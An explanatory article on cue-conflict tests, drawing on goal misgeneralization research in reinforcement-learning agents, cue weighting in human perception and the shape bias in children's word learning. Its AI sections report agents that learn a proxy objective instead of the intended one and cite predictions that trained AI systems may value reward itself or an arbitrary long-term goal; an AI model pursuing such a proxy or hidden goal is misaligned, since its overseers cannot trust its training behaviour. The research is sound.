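# Cue-conflict tests: finding which features define an agent's learned objective

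## What is a cue-conflict test for?

A cue-conflict test is an experiment that finds which piece of information guides a decision when several would be enough. Psychologists use these tests to study perception and how children learn words, and artificial intelligence researchers now run them on trained systems. The tests are useful when two features have always occurred together, because behaviour then looks the same whichever feature it depends on. The experimenter separates the features so that each calls for a different response, then records which one the subject gives.

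Suppose a company trains a courier robot to deliver parcels in office buildings. Every parcel belongs at the door with the blue label, and the designers reward the robot whenever it puts the parcel down there. In every training corridor, that door is also the leftmost one. The robot eventually delivers without a mistake, but it may have learned to go to the blue label or to the leftmost door. Both habits earn the same reward in training, so the designers can't use the training score to tell which one the robot learned. Moving the label to another door and watching where the robot goes would give them evidence for one or the other.

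| Case | Where the blue label is | "Go to the blue label" predicts | "Go to the leftmost door" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Leftmost door, familiar corridor | Leftmost door | Leftmost door |
| Congruent test | Leftmost door, new corridor | Leftmost door | Leftmost door |
| Conflict test | Third door from the left, new corridor | Third door | Leftmost door |

A cue is any piece of information in the input that could guide a decision. The cues here are colour and position. The two rules in the table are candidate objectives because both fit everything the robot did in training. Delivery to the label is the intended objective. Delivery to the leftmost door is a proxy, which means that it coincided with the intended objective in training but is not the same thing. The two rules lead to different predictions only in the conflict test. The congruent test is a control. If the robot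 wanders in a new corridor even when the label is on the leftmost door, it has trouble with new corridors, and its wandering in the conflict test is not evidence about its objective.

The robot is a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that acts, receives a number (the reward) measuring how well things went by its designers' standards, and changes itself to get higher rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The reward shapes the policy, but a policy can earn full reward without containing anything like the designers' scoring rule. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrated this in several agents, including one that ran to the end of a video-game level and ignored the coin that was its only source of reward. A language model is a program that has learned from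 a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. If it is given a description of a situation and its output is treated as a command, it also becomes an agent with a policy.

### Why training leaves the question open

Machine-learning researchers call the robot's problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is the standard statement of it. The paper defines a training procedure as underspecified when it could return many different solutions that do about equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. If those solutions behave differently on other data, the procedure cannot pick the right one, because it compares only their scores.

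Their simplest illustration uses a textbook epidemic model instead of a neural network. In the model, infected people pass the disease on at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, while nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, and both fit the first weeks. But at the peak, the first pair of values has about 30% of the population infectious at once, and the second has under 5%. A count from near the peak would therefore distinguish the two pairs, while more counts from the first weeks would help little.

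Large networks behave in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, fifty times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. On ordinary test pictures, the fifty copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The wider spread points to underspecification, because a defect that the training data made unavoidable ought to appear in every copy. The lower average alone would show only that pixelated pictures are hard. Reinforcement-learning agents also vary in this way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that retraining a maze agent with a new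 seed could change which of two objects it headed for without reducing its skill at getting there. Two courier robots trained in the same way might therefore respond differently to a moved label, so a conflict test on one is evidence about that robot, not necessarily the other.

A few odd corridors in training may not be enough to prevent a robot from learning the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why. It calls a training situation "distinguishing" if an agent can do as well as possible by the proxy and still fall short by the intended goal. Suppose the reward for a delivery runs from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training corridors is distinguishing. A robot that always goes left loses nothing in the other corridors and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most α. Real training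 stops somewhat short of perfection, say within ε of the best possible score. Whenever α ≤ ε, the robot that always goes left scores well enough for training to stop there. If the label is out of place in one delivery in 200, for example, that robot still scores 99.5%. The theorem establishes only that training can produce this robot. Whether it does depends on which solutions the learning method finds more easily.

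The same reasoning applies to powerful AI systems. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists some rival predictions about what will motivate them: reward for its own sake, a patchwork of context-dependent habits, or an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The justification for each is that a system with that motivation would behave in ways that reinforcement learning rewards highly. Good behaviour in training is therefore poor evidence for choosing among them.

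### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

Three questions about an agent like the courier can have different answers, though people tend to treat them as one: which cue the agent follows when the cues disagree, which cue it needs, and which outcome it works towards.

A cue-conflict test directly measures preference, which is the cue an agent follows when cues disagree. Reliance is how much performance falls when the experimenter removes one cue without introducing a conflict. For example, a robot might treat a blue label anywhere in view as the sign of a delivery corridor, and then drive to the left end. In conflict tests it chooses the leftmost door every time, so its preference is only for position. But if the experimenter paints over the labels, the robot stops delivering, so it also relies heavily on colour.

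There is a real dispute of this kind about image classifiers. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that a cue may win a conflict because it is more conspicuous, even though the classifier depends on a different cue in ordinary pictures. In their experiments, networks with a reputation for choosing texture over shape lost far more accuracy when the researchers scrambled local shapes than when they smoothed texture away. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, agree that preference and reliance are different quantities, so the findings need not contradict each other, but they object to how people measure reliance. A large loss may mean that the system depends on the cue, or that the method of removal destroyed much useful information.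 When they compared removals that did similar damage, they found that the networks relied more on texture. The courier's designers would face the same problem. Painting over a label is a small change, but arranging the doors so that none is leftmost means rebuilding the corridor, and a robot can fail in a rebuilt corridor for many reasons.

Sensitivity is how well an agent can use a cue, regardless of which cue it prefers. A preference score can hide differences in sensitivity. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier that gets the shape right in 8% of cases and the texture in 2% with one that gets them right in 80% and 20%. Shape makes up four fifths of the correct answers for both, although the first classifier recognises hardly anything. A single-cue test, in which only one cue is informative, can measure sensitivity directly.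 For example, a tester could put a blue label on one door of a round lobby, where no door is leftmost, and see whether the robot finds it. A robot with a black-and-white camera would fail, and its designers should then change the camera before examining its objective.

### From cues to goals

Much of this vocabulary comes from work on perception and classifiers, and it applies to goals only by analogy. A classifier takes a picture and returns a name for it. Saying that it classifies by texture describes how the input determines the output; the classifier does not steer towards any later state of the world. An agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which it must act next. If the courier's goal is to reach the blue label, its actions should vary with its starting point in whatever way brings it to the label.

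William James illustrated this distinction in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go around it. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs over it. He changes his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only by luck. James took this ability to change path as the mark of a mind, but one can use the test without drawing that conclusion.

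The table omitted one candidate rule for the courier robot: "turn left out of the lift and stop after ten metres." If this rule works in every training corridor and the conflict test keeps the lift in the same place, it predicts that the robot will go to the leftmost door, just as "go to the leftmost door" does. The two rules predict different behaviour if the robot starts from the far staircase or a trolley blocks its way. A robot that seeks the leftmost door would find a new route to it, while one that memorised the movement would still turn left and stop after ten metres, wherever that happened to be.

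Langosco and colleagues measured this contrast in a small grid of squares. They generated several kinds of path and computed how probable it was that each came from an agent seeking some square rather than from a fixed rule with no goal. When the goal had moved and the path still led competently to its old location, the probability of a goal-seeking agent was 0.9999, the same as for paths to the correct square. It was 0.07 for a walker that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. So competent travel is evidence of a goal even when it leads to the wrong place. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, which is easy to write down for a grid but very hard for an office building.

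What the robot does on arrival also matters. Suppose that in the conflict test it drives to the leftmost door, finds no label there, and goes back along the corridor to the blue label. Then the label was its objective, and it was using position as a cue to where the label would be. If it instead leaves the parcel at the leftmost door and drives away, that door is the better account of its objective. Recording only the direction in which the robot set off would not distinguish these two cases.

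For this reason, "learned objective" means the outcome that best explains what a trained agent competently works towards across situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar standard. It defines behaviour as consistent with a goal if the behaviour can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, and it does not require the agent to represent the goal internally or desire it. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, as in the training corridors.

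We need to measure an agent's competence separately, or an unskilled agent will seem to lack a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores agents on how fully they use their abilities, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully. An agent that measures badly and builds a poor tower can still score 1 if it did its best.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, varied the starting point for OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved one square at a time through grids drawn in text. The model made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered grids, which may only reflect limited capability. They found no significant change when they rotated or mirrored a grid, or swapped the start with the goal, so the model was probably not following a habit tied to particular layouts.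 Its instructions named the goal, though, so the experiment is evidence of how steadily a model pursues a goal it has been given, which is easier to establish than what training alone would have it pursue. Even so, when there was a key but no door to open, the model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its rare wasted moves were towards it.

No set of cue-conflict tests can completely determine an agent's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. It might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score for it indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. Amin and Singh had already analysed a related difficulty in inferring rewards from behaviour. Similarly, the courier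 might seek the blue label, any blue object, or one particular tenant's office. But its designers don't need a complete description of its goal. They want to know whether parcels will reach the right door after the next refurbishment. They can test the goals they have thought of in corridors where those goals would lead the courier to different doors, such as one with a blue umbrella stand outside the wrong door.

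## How much does each cue count in human perception?

In 1964 the psychologists Irvin Rock and Jack Victor described an experiment in which people held a 25 mm wide plastic square through a silk cloth while looking at it through a lens that halved its apparent size. The cloth hid their fingers, and nobody noticed anything odd. They then picked a matching square from a set by touch alone. Hershberger and Misceo (1996) report in *Touch dominates haptic estimates of discordant visual-haptic size* that the matches averaged 16.2 mm, close to the 15.8 mm that people reported when they only looked through the lens.

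Psychologists came to call this dominance of sight over touch "visual capture", but which sense dominates depends on the task. *Merging the senses into a robust percept* (Ernst and Bülthoff, 2004) describes an experiment by Shams and colleagues in which people who saw one flash and heard two beeps often reported two flashes. Hearing is usually the more precise sense for timing, and sight for size and position. Ernst and Bülthoff also point out that touch had a small but consistent influence even on Rock and Victor's observers.

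Which sense dominates can also depend on how people give their answers. Hershberger and Misceo ran a similar lens experiment with 72 students. When the students chose a match by eye, their answers followed the size they saw, and when they chose by feel, their answers followed the size they felt, even if they did not know in advance which method they would use. Hershberger and Misceo suspect that Rock and Victor's observers may have ignored how the square felt and looked for something that felt the way the square had looked.

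In a 1966 experiment, Klein asked people to judge the width of a peg that looked wider than it felt. Klein scored each answer on a scale where 0 matched their judgement from touch alone and 1 matched their judgement from sight alone. The 18-year-olds averaged 0.14. This score is more informative than just knowing that touch had the greater influence, because it also measures how much sight contributed. Over the following decades, researchers increasingly asked what weight each cue gets, and why.

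### The weighted-average model

Let A and B be two cues to the same quantity, such as the seen height and the felt height of a ridge. Each provides an estimate, SA or SB, which is right on average but varies from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of σA or σB. In the simplest model, the observer combines them as

S = wA·SA + wB·SB, where wA + wB = 1.

If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the variance of S is wA²σA² + wB²σB². Some choice of weights makes this as small as possible, and a little calculus finds it:

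wA = (1/σA²) / (1/σA² + 1/σB²), and wB = (1/σB²) / (1/σA² + 1/σB²).

Researchers call 1/σ² a cue's reliability, so each cue's weight is proportional to its reliability. The combined estimate then has variance σA²σB² / (σA² + σB²), which is lower than the variance of either cue alone.

Suppose σA = 1 and σB = 2. The reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is 0.8, which makes the combined σ about 0.89, so even the noisier cue B improves the estimate slightly. Weighting the cues equally would raise the variance to 1.25, which is worse than the variance of 1 from cue A alone. If an experimenter shifts cue B by 1 and leaves cue A unchanged, the estimate moves by 0.2.

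This model already explains visual capture. If one cue's σ is ten times the other's, the noisier cue's weight is about 0.01, so an observer who uses both cues will seem to use only the more reliable one.

For the formulas to apply, the errors must be independent and roughly bell-shaped, neither cue may be biased, and the two estimates must be in the same units. Raw cues often are not in the same units. For example, the shrinking of the spots on a receding surface indicates depth only up to an unknown scale. In *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995) discuss converting cues to common units, which they call cue promotion.

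### Seeing and feeling a ridge

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published the best-known test of the model. Four observers judged the height of a simulated raised bar. A mirror reflected a three-dimensional picture of the bar, made of dots, and two motorised devices pushed back against the thumb and index finger where its edges would have been. In each trial the observers examined two bars for a second each and indicated which was taller. Ernst and Banks made sight less reliable by scattering the dots in depth, with four levels of noise from 0% to 200% of the distance between the bar and its background.

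The first tests used one cue at a time. Using touch alone, observers needed a height difference of about 8.5% of the standard bar's 55 mm, or 4.7 mm, to pick the taller bar 84% of the time. Using sight alone, they needed about 4% with the clearest picture and 20% with the noisiest. From these figures, the weight for sight can be predicted before any conflict test. It is about 0.82 with the clearest picture and 0.15 with the noisiest.

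In the conflict tests that followed, the seen and felt heights of one bar averaged 55 mm but differed by 3 or 6 mm, in either direction. Observers compared it with a bar whose seen and felt heights agreed, and the experimenters worked out which consistent bar seemed equally tall. Suppose a bar that looked 58 mm tall and felt 52 mm tall matched a consistent bar of 57 mm. The match is 5 mm above the felt height, and the gap between the felt and seen heights is 6 mm, so the weight for sight is 5/6, or 0.83.

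The measured weights were close to the predictions. As the noise increased, the matches moved from near the seen height to near the felt height, which Ernst and Bülthoff describe as a smooth change from visual capture to capture by touch. The noise level varied at random from trial to trial, so the observers must have adjusted within the second they had with each bar. None of them noticed the conflicts. Their thresholds with both senses together were also about as low as the model predicted.

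So the same person, doing the same task, follows sight or touch depending on how clear the picture is. A preference measured in one set of conditions may not hold in another, and this could also be true of machines. A courier robot that follows the blue label in a bright corridor might follow position in a dim one.

### Perturbation analysis

Ernst and Banks used a method called perturbation analysis, in which the experimenter shifts one cue slightly, leaves the others alone, and measures how far the judgement shifts with it. *A Perturbation Analysis of Depth-Perception from Combinations of Texture and Motion Cues* (Young, Landy and Maloney, 1993) applied the method to depth perception. *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule* (Landy, Maloney and Young, 1990) reports an earlier, smaller experiment that shows how it works.

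The observer saw a spotted cylinder, like the front half of a tin can, rocking back and forth on a screen. The shapes of the spots (texture) and their motion each indicated how far the cylinder bulged, and the computer could set the two depths separately. Motion always indicated 6.6 cm, while texture indicated between 4.4 and 8.8 cm. The observer compared this cylinder with a second one beside it, whose two cues agreed, and chose the one that seemed to bulge further. From many such choices, the experimenters found how deep the second cylinder had to be to look as deep as the first at each texture setting.

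The matching depth rose in a straight line with the texture depth. Each extra centimetre of texture depth added 0.62 cm to the depth the observer saw, so the cue weight of texture was 0.62. When the experimenters made the spots irregular, so that their shapes were a poorer guide to depth, the weight fell to 0.41, and with still more irregular spots it fell to 0.18. These results come only from Young, one of the experimenters, so they are better as an illustration of the method than as evidence about people in general.

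Researchers usually express the size of the conflict between cues in just-noticeable differences. Two stimuli are one just-noticeable difference apart when an observer can tell which is greater at some fixed rate, commonly 84% of the time. Each judgement compares two noisy estimates, so at the 84% rate this distance is √2 times the σ of a single estimate. *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration* (Scarfe, 2022) cites the standard advice from Rohde, van Dam and Ernst to use conflicts of 1 to 1.5 just-noticeable differences and never more than 2. The effect of a much smaller conflict is hard to measure, because a cue with a weight of 0.2 moves the judgement by only a fifth of the conflict. If the conflict is much larger, the observer may stop combining the cues in the usual way.

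The largest conflict between sight and touch in Ernst and Banks's experiment was 6 mm. Nobody noticed it, although it was about 1.3 just-noticeable differences for touch and, with the clearest picture, about 2.7 for sight.

### What large conflicts do

An observer has a good statistical reason to treat a large discrepancy between cues differently from a small one. If five cues place an object two metres away and a sixth places it at twenty, the sixth is probably wrong and should be discounted. Landy and colleagues tested whether people do this by extending the range of texture depths to 17.5 cm while motion indicated 10.9 cm. The effect of texture seemed to level off at the far end, but they did not find the data compelling. They also questioned this explanation because, with only two cues, there is no majority, and the observer needs some other reason to trust one over the other.

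Girshick and Banks later found a clearer pattern in judgements of how steeply a surface slants. The cues were texture and binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' views. *Proscription supports robust perceptual integration by suppression in human visual cortex* (Rideaux and Welchman, 2018) summarises the results. As the conflict between the cues grew, the perceived slant at first moved away from the more reliable cue, as expected if observers average the cues. With larger conflicts, it returned to the more reliable cue. The precision of the judgements fell and then recovered to about what that cue would give alone.

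The weighted average predicts that two cues are better than one however much they disagree, because its formula for the combined variance does not contain the difference between SA and SB. Rideaux and Welchman tested that prediction with a texture cue about twice as reliable as the disparity cue. When the two conflicted, people discriminated slants less well than they did from texture alone, a result the weighted average can't produce.

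A second possibility is that the observer decides that the cues come from different things. A ventriloquist's audience hears the voice coming from the puppet because the puppet's mouth moves in time with it and is close by. If the puppet were at the other end of the stage, the audience would probably hear a voice in one place and see a mouth moving in another. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, turned this idea into a model. Their observer works out the probability P that a sight and a sound have a single cause, using the distance between them and a prior expectation about how often sights and sounds go together. The estimate of where the sound came from is then

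P × (the best estimate if there is one cause) + (1 − P) × (the best estimate from the sound alone).

In a test of the causal model, nineteen people saw a brief visual pattern and heard a burst of noise, each at one of five positions from 10° left to 10° right of centre, and reported the position of both. Sight was much more precise than hearing, with a σ of about 2° against 9°, so a plain weighted average would give sight a weight of about 0.95 and place almost every sound at the pattern's position. Sight actually influenced the reported sound positions less than this, and its influence declined as the distance between pattern and sound grew. The causal model, with four parameters fitted to 250 data points, accounted for 97% of the variance in the responses, compared with 56% for the model that always combines the cues.

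With the fitted values, the model puts the probability of a single cause at about 0.39 when both signals seem to come from straight ahead, and at about 0.08 when one seems to come from 10° to the left and the other from 10° to the right. People shift gradually from combining cues to separating them, as *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* also reports for behavioural studies more generally. An experimenter who tested only the widest separation would conclude that sight hardly affects where people hear a sound. That is true at 20° but a poor guide to smaller separations, such as those at a puppet show.

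The same problem can affect any cue-conflict test. A mild conflict measures how the observer weighs cues that seem to belong together, but a severe one may measure how it decides whether they do. If the courier's designers stuck the blue label on the ceiling and the robot went left, it might be treating the label as irrelevant there, even if it relies on labels on doors.

Körding and colleagues also explain a strange result that could mislead an experimenter. In data from another experiment, people pointed to a sound and then reported whether it shared a source with a flash. When they reported two sources, they tended to point slightly away from the flash, as if it had repelled the sound. The model reproduces this pattern without any repulsion. Because hearing is noisy, a sound sometimes seems further from the flash than it is, and that is when the observer decides there were two sources.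 Sorting the trials by the observer's report therefore selects the errors that point away from the flash.

### Averaging or switching?

Even when the conflict is small, a cue weight does not reveal how the observer arrived at the answer. Consider someone who never averages, and who uses cue A on 80% of occasions and cue B on the other 20%. If the experimenter shifts cue B by 1, the answer moves by 1 on a fifth of occasions and stays put on the rest. The mean shift is 0.2, exactly as it was for the person who averages. Scarfe compares both strategies with a third, in which the observer always uses the more reliable cue. With σA = 1 and σB = 2 as before, they give these results:

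| Strategy | Mean shift when cue B moves by 1 | σ of the answers when the cues agree |
|---|---|---|
| Average the cues with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| Switch, using A 80% of the time and B 20% | 0.2 | 1.26 |
| Always use cue A | 0 | 1.00 |

Averaging the cues and switching between them can produce the same mean answer, but the spread of the answers differs. Someone who averages is more precise than someone who uses only the better cue, and someone who switches is less precise. When the cues conflict, the switcher's answers should also become more scattered, because some follow one cue and some the other. Landy and colleagues checked for this extra scatter in their cylinder experiment and found none.

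Recent evidence suggests that people differ in whether they combine cues. In *Learning new perceptual skills*, Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026) tested how precisely people judged distance from two familiar cues, disparity and the size of the image. Of 70 people, 52 were more precise with both cues than with their better one alone. The researchers also spent about an hour teaching people to judge distance from a new cue, the pitch of a sound. When disparity was then made less reliable, people gave more weight to pitch, as the weighted-average model predicts. Yet as a group they were no more precise with disparity and pitch together than with the better of the two. Anyone who had measured only the weights would have concluded that people had learned to combine the cues, when many may have been switching between them. The possible gain in precision was small enough to miss easily, but the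 result was the same among the 17 people whose two cues were most nearly equal in precision.

Weighing both cues is harder to distinguish from switching between them when the only possible answers are A and B. A courier robot can't deliver to a point four fifths of the way between two doors. If it chooses the labelled door in 80% of conflict tests, it may be weighing both cues every time and usually favouring colour, or it may be using colour on some runs and position on others, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

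Scarfe's second objection is that bias in one cue can hide the effect of shifting the other. Suppose cue A has a weight of 0.8 and is biased low by 0.25, which lowers the combined estimate by 0.2. Shifting cue B up by 1 raises the estimate by 0.2, so the two effects cancel. The experimenter sees no shift and concludes that cue B has no weight. In general, the bias that hides the effect of a shift Δ is −Δ·σA²/σB², which is small when cue A is much more reliable than cue B. The risk is greatest when the experimenter tests only one size of conflict. A constant bias shifts every answer equally, including those in congruent tests, so it does not change the slope of a line fitted across several conflict sizes. A bias that varies with the stimulus could still distort the slope.

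Single-cue tests can also go wrong. Removing a cue is often impossible, and some experimenters have instead held it constant while varying the other. But the observer still takes the constant cue as evidence that nothing has changed. Take a cue A with a true σ of 1 and a cue B with a true σ of 2. If A stays fixed while B varies, each change in B has only a fifth of its proper effect on the judgement, so B's σ appears to be 10. The same mistake makes A's σ appear to be 1.25. Cue A then seems eight times as precise as cue B, when it is only twice as precise, and the weights predicted from these figures are badly wrong. Ernst and Banks avoided this problem because an observer can feel a bar without seeing it. Texture and motion are harder to separate, because a surface needs some visible texture for its motion to show.

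Scarfe also tested how well ordinary experiments can tell the strategies apart. He simulated nearly 15 million observers who averaged their cues, and checked how often a statistical test on their precision would rule out that they were using only the better cue. With four observers, 150 trials per measurement and one cue twice as precise as the other, all within the usual recommendations, the test succeeded only about a quarter of the time. In a second set of simulations, he plotted observers' results against a model's predictions and fitted a straight line, as many researchers do. The line often fitted well even when the predictions came from the wrong model, because the predictions of two rival models can both rise and fall with the results.

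There are more rivals than these three. *Texture and haptic cues in slant discrimination* (2005) reports weights that depended on reliability, but without the gain in precision that the best possible combination would bring. In *Image statistics determine the integration of visual cues to motion-in-depth*, Goutcher, Murray and Benz (2022) had people judge the speed of a square moving towards or away from them. Enlarging the square made its changing size a better cue, and judgements moved towards that cue, as expected. But when the researchers inferred each cue's reliability from the judgements, disparity seemed to have become less reliable, although they had not changed it. The standard model can't explain this. Their model did better because it included the probability of each combination of viewing distance and distance moved, given each signal. *Perceiving depth from texture and disparity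 cues* goes further, arguing against the idea that the visual system keeps track of reliability at all.

The remedy is to compare rival models in conditions where their predictions differ. Scarfe recommends first simulating the whole experiment with observers who follow each strategy, to find out how often the planned design could distinguish them. Averaging is easiest to distinguish from using the better cue when the two cues are equally reliable. Averaging then reduces σ by 29% relative to the better cue alone, compared with 11% when one cue's σ is half the other's. The experimenter should measure the mean as well as the spread, because the two strategies also predict different shifts in a conflict. Ernst and Banks's evidence is therefore stronger than their thresholds alone, since their observers' matches moved gradually from sight to touch instead of jumping between them. But when Scarfe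 replotted the thresholds, they clearly separated averaging from using the better sense at only one of the four noise levels, 133%.

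## Which features do children use to extend a new word?

If an adult holds up a blue wooden object shaped like a U and calls it a dax, a child could take the word to mean anything of that shape, anything made of wood or anything of about that size. The one example fits all these meanings, much as the training corridors fitted both of the courier robot's candidate objectives. The child can't average the meanings, whereas an observer with two conflicting estimates of a ridge's height can hope to get close to the true height by averaging them.

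In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones turned this problem into a cue-conflict test, the novel-noun task. The experimenter shows a child an invented object, which the child can't already have a name for, and says, "This is a dax." Then the experimenter brings out test objects, some with the dax's shape but a different size or texture, and others with its size or texture but a different shape. The child has to say which of them is also a dax.

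Landau and her colleagues tested two- and three-year-olds, who mostly extended the name to objects of the same shape. Psychologists call this preference the shape bias. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues (2019) review three decades of such experiments in *Reproducibility and a unifying explanation*. They concede that the original samples were too small by today's standards, but they consider the bias a robust finding about young children. The shape bias score is the share of shape choices among all choices that match either the shape or the competing cue. Researchers later used the same score for image classifiers.

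*Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* (Yee, Jones and Smith, 2012) describes the usual modern version of the task, in which the child chooses among three objects. One matches the dax in shape, one in colour and one in texture, so a child who picked at random would choose the shape match a third of the time. Because the shape match is exact and the other two objects look quite different, the child needs little skill at analysing shapes, but does need a reason to think that shape matters.

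### The no-name control

Landau and her colleagues tested whether children choose the same-shaped object simply because shape catches the eye. They showed other children the same objects without naming any of them, and asked which one "goes with" or "matches" the first. These children did not favour shape, so the preference depends on naming. Adults, however, favour shape even when asked only to find a match, according to *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees*.

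The test objects do not make every learner choose by shape either. *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* describes a similar test on Gable, a dog who had learned the word "dax" for one object. Gable chose an object of the same size over a larger one in all ten trials, and showed no preference for the same shape.

### Wording, material and signs of life

Children do not always extend a new word by shape. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992), in *Perception, ontology, and word meaning*, summarise experiments in which three-year-olds extended a noun by shape but an adjective by colour or texture. The grammar of the noun also matters, because "a dax" implies something countable, like a cup, while "some dax" implies a stuff, like milk. Kucker and colleagues report that children who hear "a dax" go by shape whether or not the thing is solid, while English-speaking children who hear "some dax"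 shift towards material only if the thing is a non-solid substance. An experiment that used only solid objects would therefore miss the effect of "some".

Signs that an object is alive also change which features children use. When an invented object has eyes or wears shoes, English-learning two-year-olds extend its name by shape, but three-year-olds require a match in texture as well. Japanese two-year-olds already require both. Japanese marks the difference between countable things and substances less pervasively than English does, but it has separate verbs, *iru* and *aru*, for the presence of living and non-living things. In one experiment, the only hint of life was four short pipe cleaners that could pass for limbs. Japanese children who heard verbs suited to living things accepted only objects with the same shape and texture, as if the original object were an animal. English-speaking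 children used shape alone for the same objects.

### Do children attend to shape, or to kinds?

*Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2002) proposes that these patterns result from learning. On this account, a child first learns what individual names apply to, and notices that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped. After learning enough such names, the child generalises that things with the same name tend to have the same shape. Hearing a new name then draws the child's attention to shape, which makes the next name easier to learn.

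They tested this on sixteen children aged 17 months, an age when children do not yet reliably extend names by shape. Eight of them came to weekly play sessions for seven weeks and heard four invented names. Each name went with a pair of objects that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. Afterwards, the trained children extended these names to new objects by shape 88% of the time, against 36% for the untrained children. More importantly, when both the names and the objects were new, the trained children chose by shape 70% of the time, against 34% for the untrained children. According to parents' checklists, the trained children started saying an average of 41 new object names over eight weeks, while the untrained children started saying 14. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

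A second experiment, with 24 children, tested which parts of the training mattered. One group had the same training as before. A second group played with the same pairs but never heard names for them, and a third heard names for pairs that matched in colour or texture. When given new names for new objects, the first group chose by shape 65% of the time, the second 32% and the third 34%. Only the first group's vocabulary growth sped up. The second group had still learned something about shape, since they extended names by shape 62% of the time when an experimenter finally named the familiar objects, but they did not do the same with new objects.

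With eight children in each group, these percentages are rough. The vocabulary counts also come from parents who had been present at the training and might have continued it at home, though this is less of a concern because the third group's parents had heard just as much naming. Evidence from untrained children also links vocabulary to the shape bias. Kucker and colleagues report that vocabulary size predicts the bias better than age does. Children who know unusually many names for solid things grouped by material, such as chalk and ice, are less likely to show it. Shape may not be special to the learning process, since *Beyond the Shape of Things* reports that experimenters can teach infants to extend nouns by what objects do. It suggests that infants begin with shape because they can see it at once, whereas they have to watch or handle an object to discover its function.

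Gil Diesendruck and Paul Bloom agree that children choose by shape but give a different reason. In *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?* (2003), they argue that children take "dax" to name a kind of thing and treat shape as evidence of kind. Shape is good evidence because things with the same biology or the same intended use tend to look alike.

Choosing the object with the same shape can't settle this dispute, because an invented object gives a child almost nothing except its appearance to judge its kind by. A child who thinks that daxes are things of this shape will pick the same object as one who thinks that daxes are a kind of thing recognisable by shape. The courier's designers had the same difficulty with a robot that drove to the leftmost door, since its goal might be that door, or might be the label, with the door's position serving only as a cue to where the label was.

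One way to separate the two explanations is to set an object's shape against its function. Diesendruck and Bloom review several such experiments, which had contradictory results. In some, children as old as five chose by shape even when function favored a different choice, while in others two-year-olds chose by function. Bloom attributes the contradiction to differences in the functions tested. Almost anything absorbent can wipe up water, so that use is weak evidence of what an object's maker intended. An object that paints four parallel lines was probably designed to do so, and children who saw that function gave it more weight than shape.

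The question "Which one goes with this?" leaves out the name, but it also gives children no reason to think about kinds. Diesendruck and Bloom therefore added a third question, which mentioned kinds without giving a name, and put each question to a separate group of Hebrew-speaking children. Each child saw four sets of objects, so random picking would give 1.33 shape choices on average.

| Question | If names direct attention to shape | If shape is evidence of kind | Shape choices out of 4, age three | Shape choices out of 4, age two |
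|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which one of these is also a Patoo?" | Shape | Shape | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Which is "of the same kind"? | No preference | Shape | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Which "goes with" this? | No preference | No preference | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Only the middle row separates the explanations, and it favours the one based on kinds. The original no-name control had shown that children don't always go by shape when they compare objects, but it could not show that they go by shape only for names.

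A further experiment avoided the word "kind" as well. Three-year-olds heard a fact about the first object and had to say which other object it was also true of. When the fact concerned the sort of thing the object was, such as "It was made at Isradex factories", they chose by shape an average of 2.7 times out of 4. When the fact was incidental, such as "My uncle gave this to me", they did so 2.0 times. Diesendruck and Bloom expected a difference in this direction, but 2.0 is still above the random rate. They suggest that children who thought there must be a right answer may have fallen back on shape, but admit that this explanation is ad hoc.

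These results do not refute the training study. Diesendruck and Bloom's two-year-olds averaged two years and eight months, more than a year older than Smith's children at the start of training. By that age, a habit that began with names could have spread to other judgements about kinds. Diesendruck and Bloom say that they did not test where the bias comes from.
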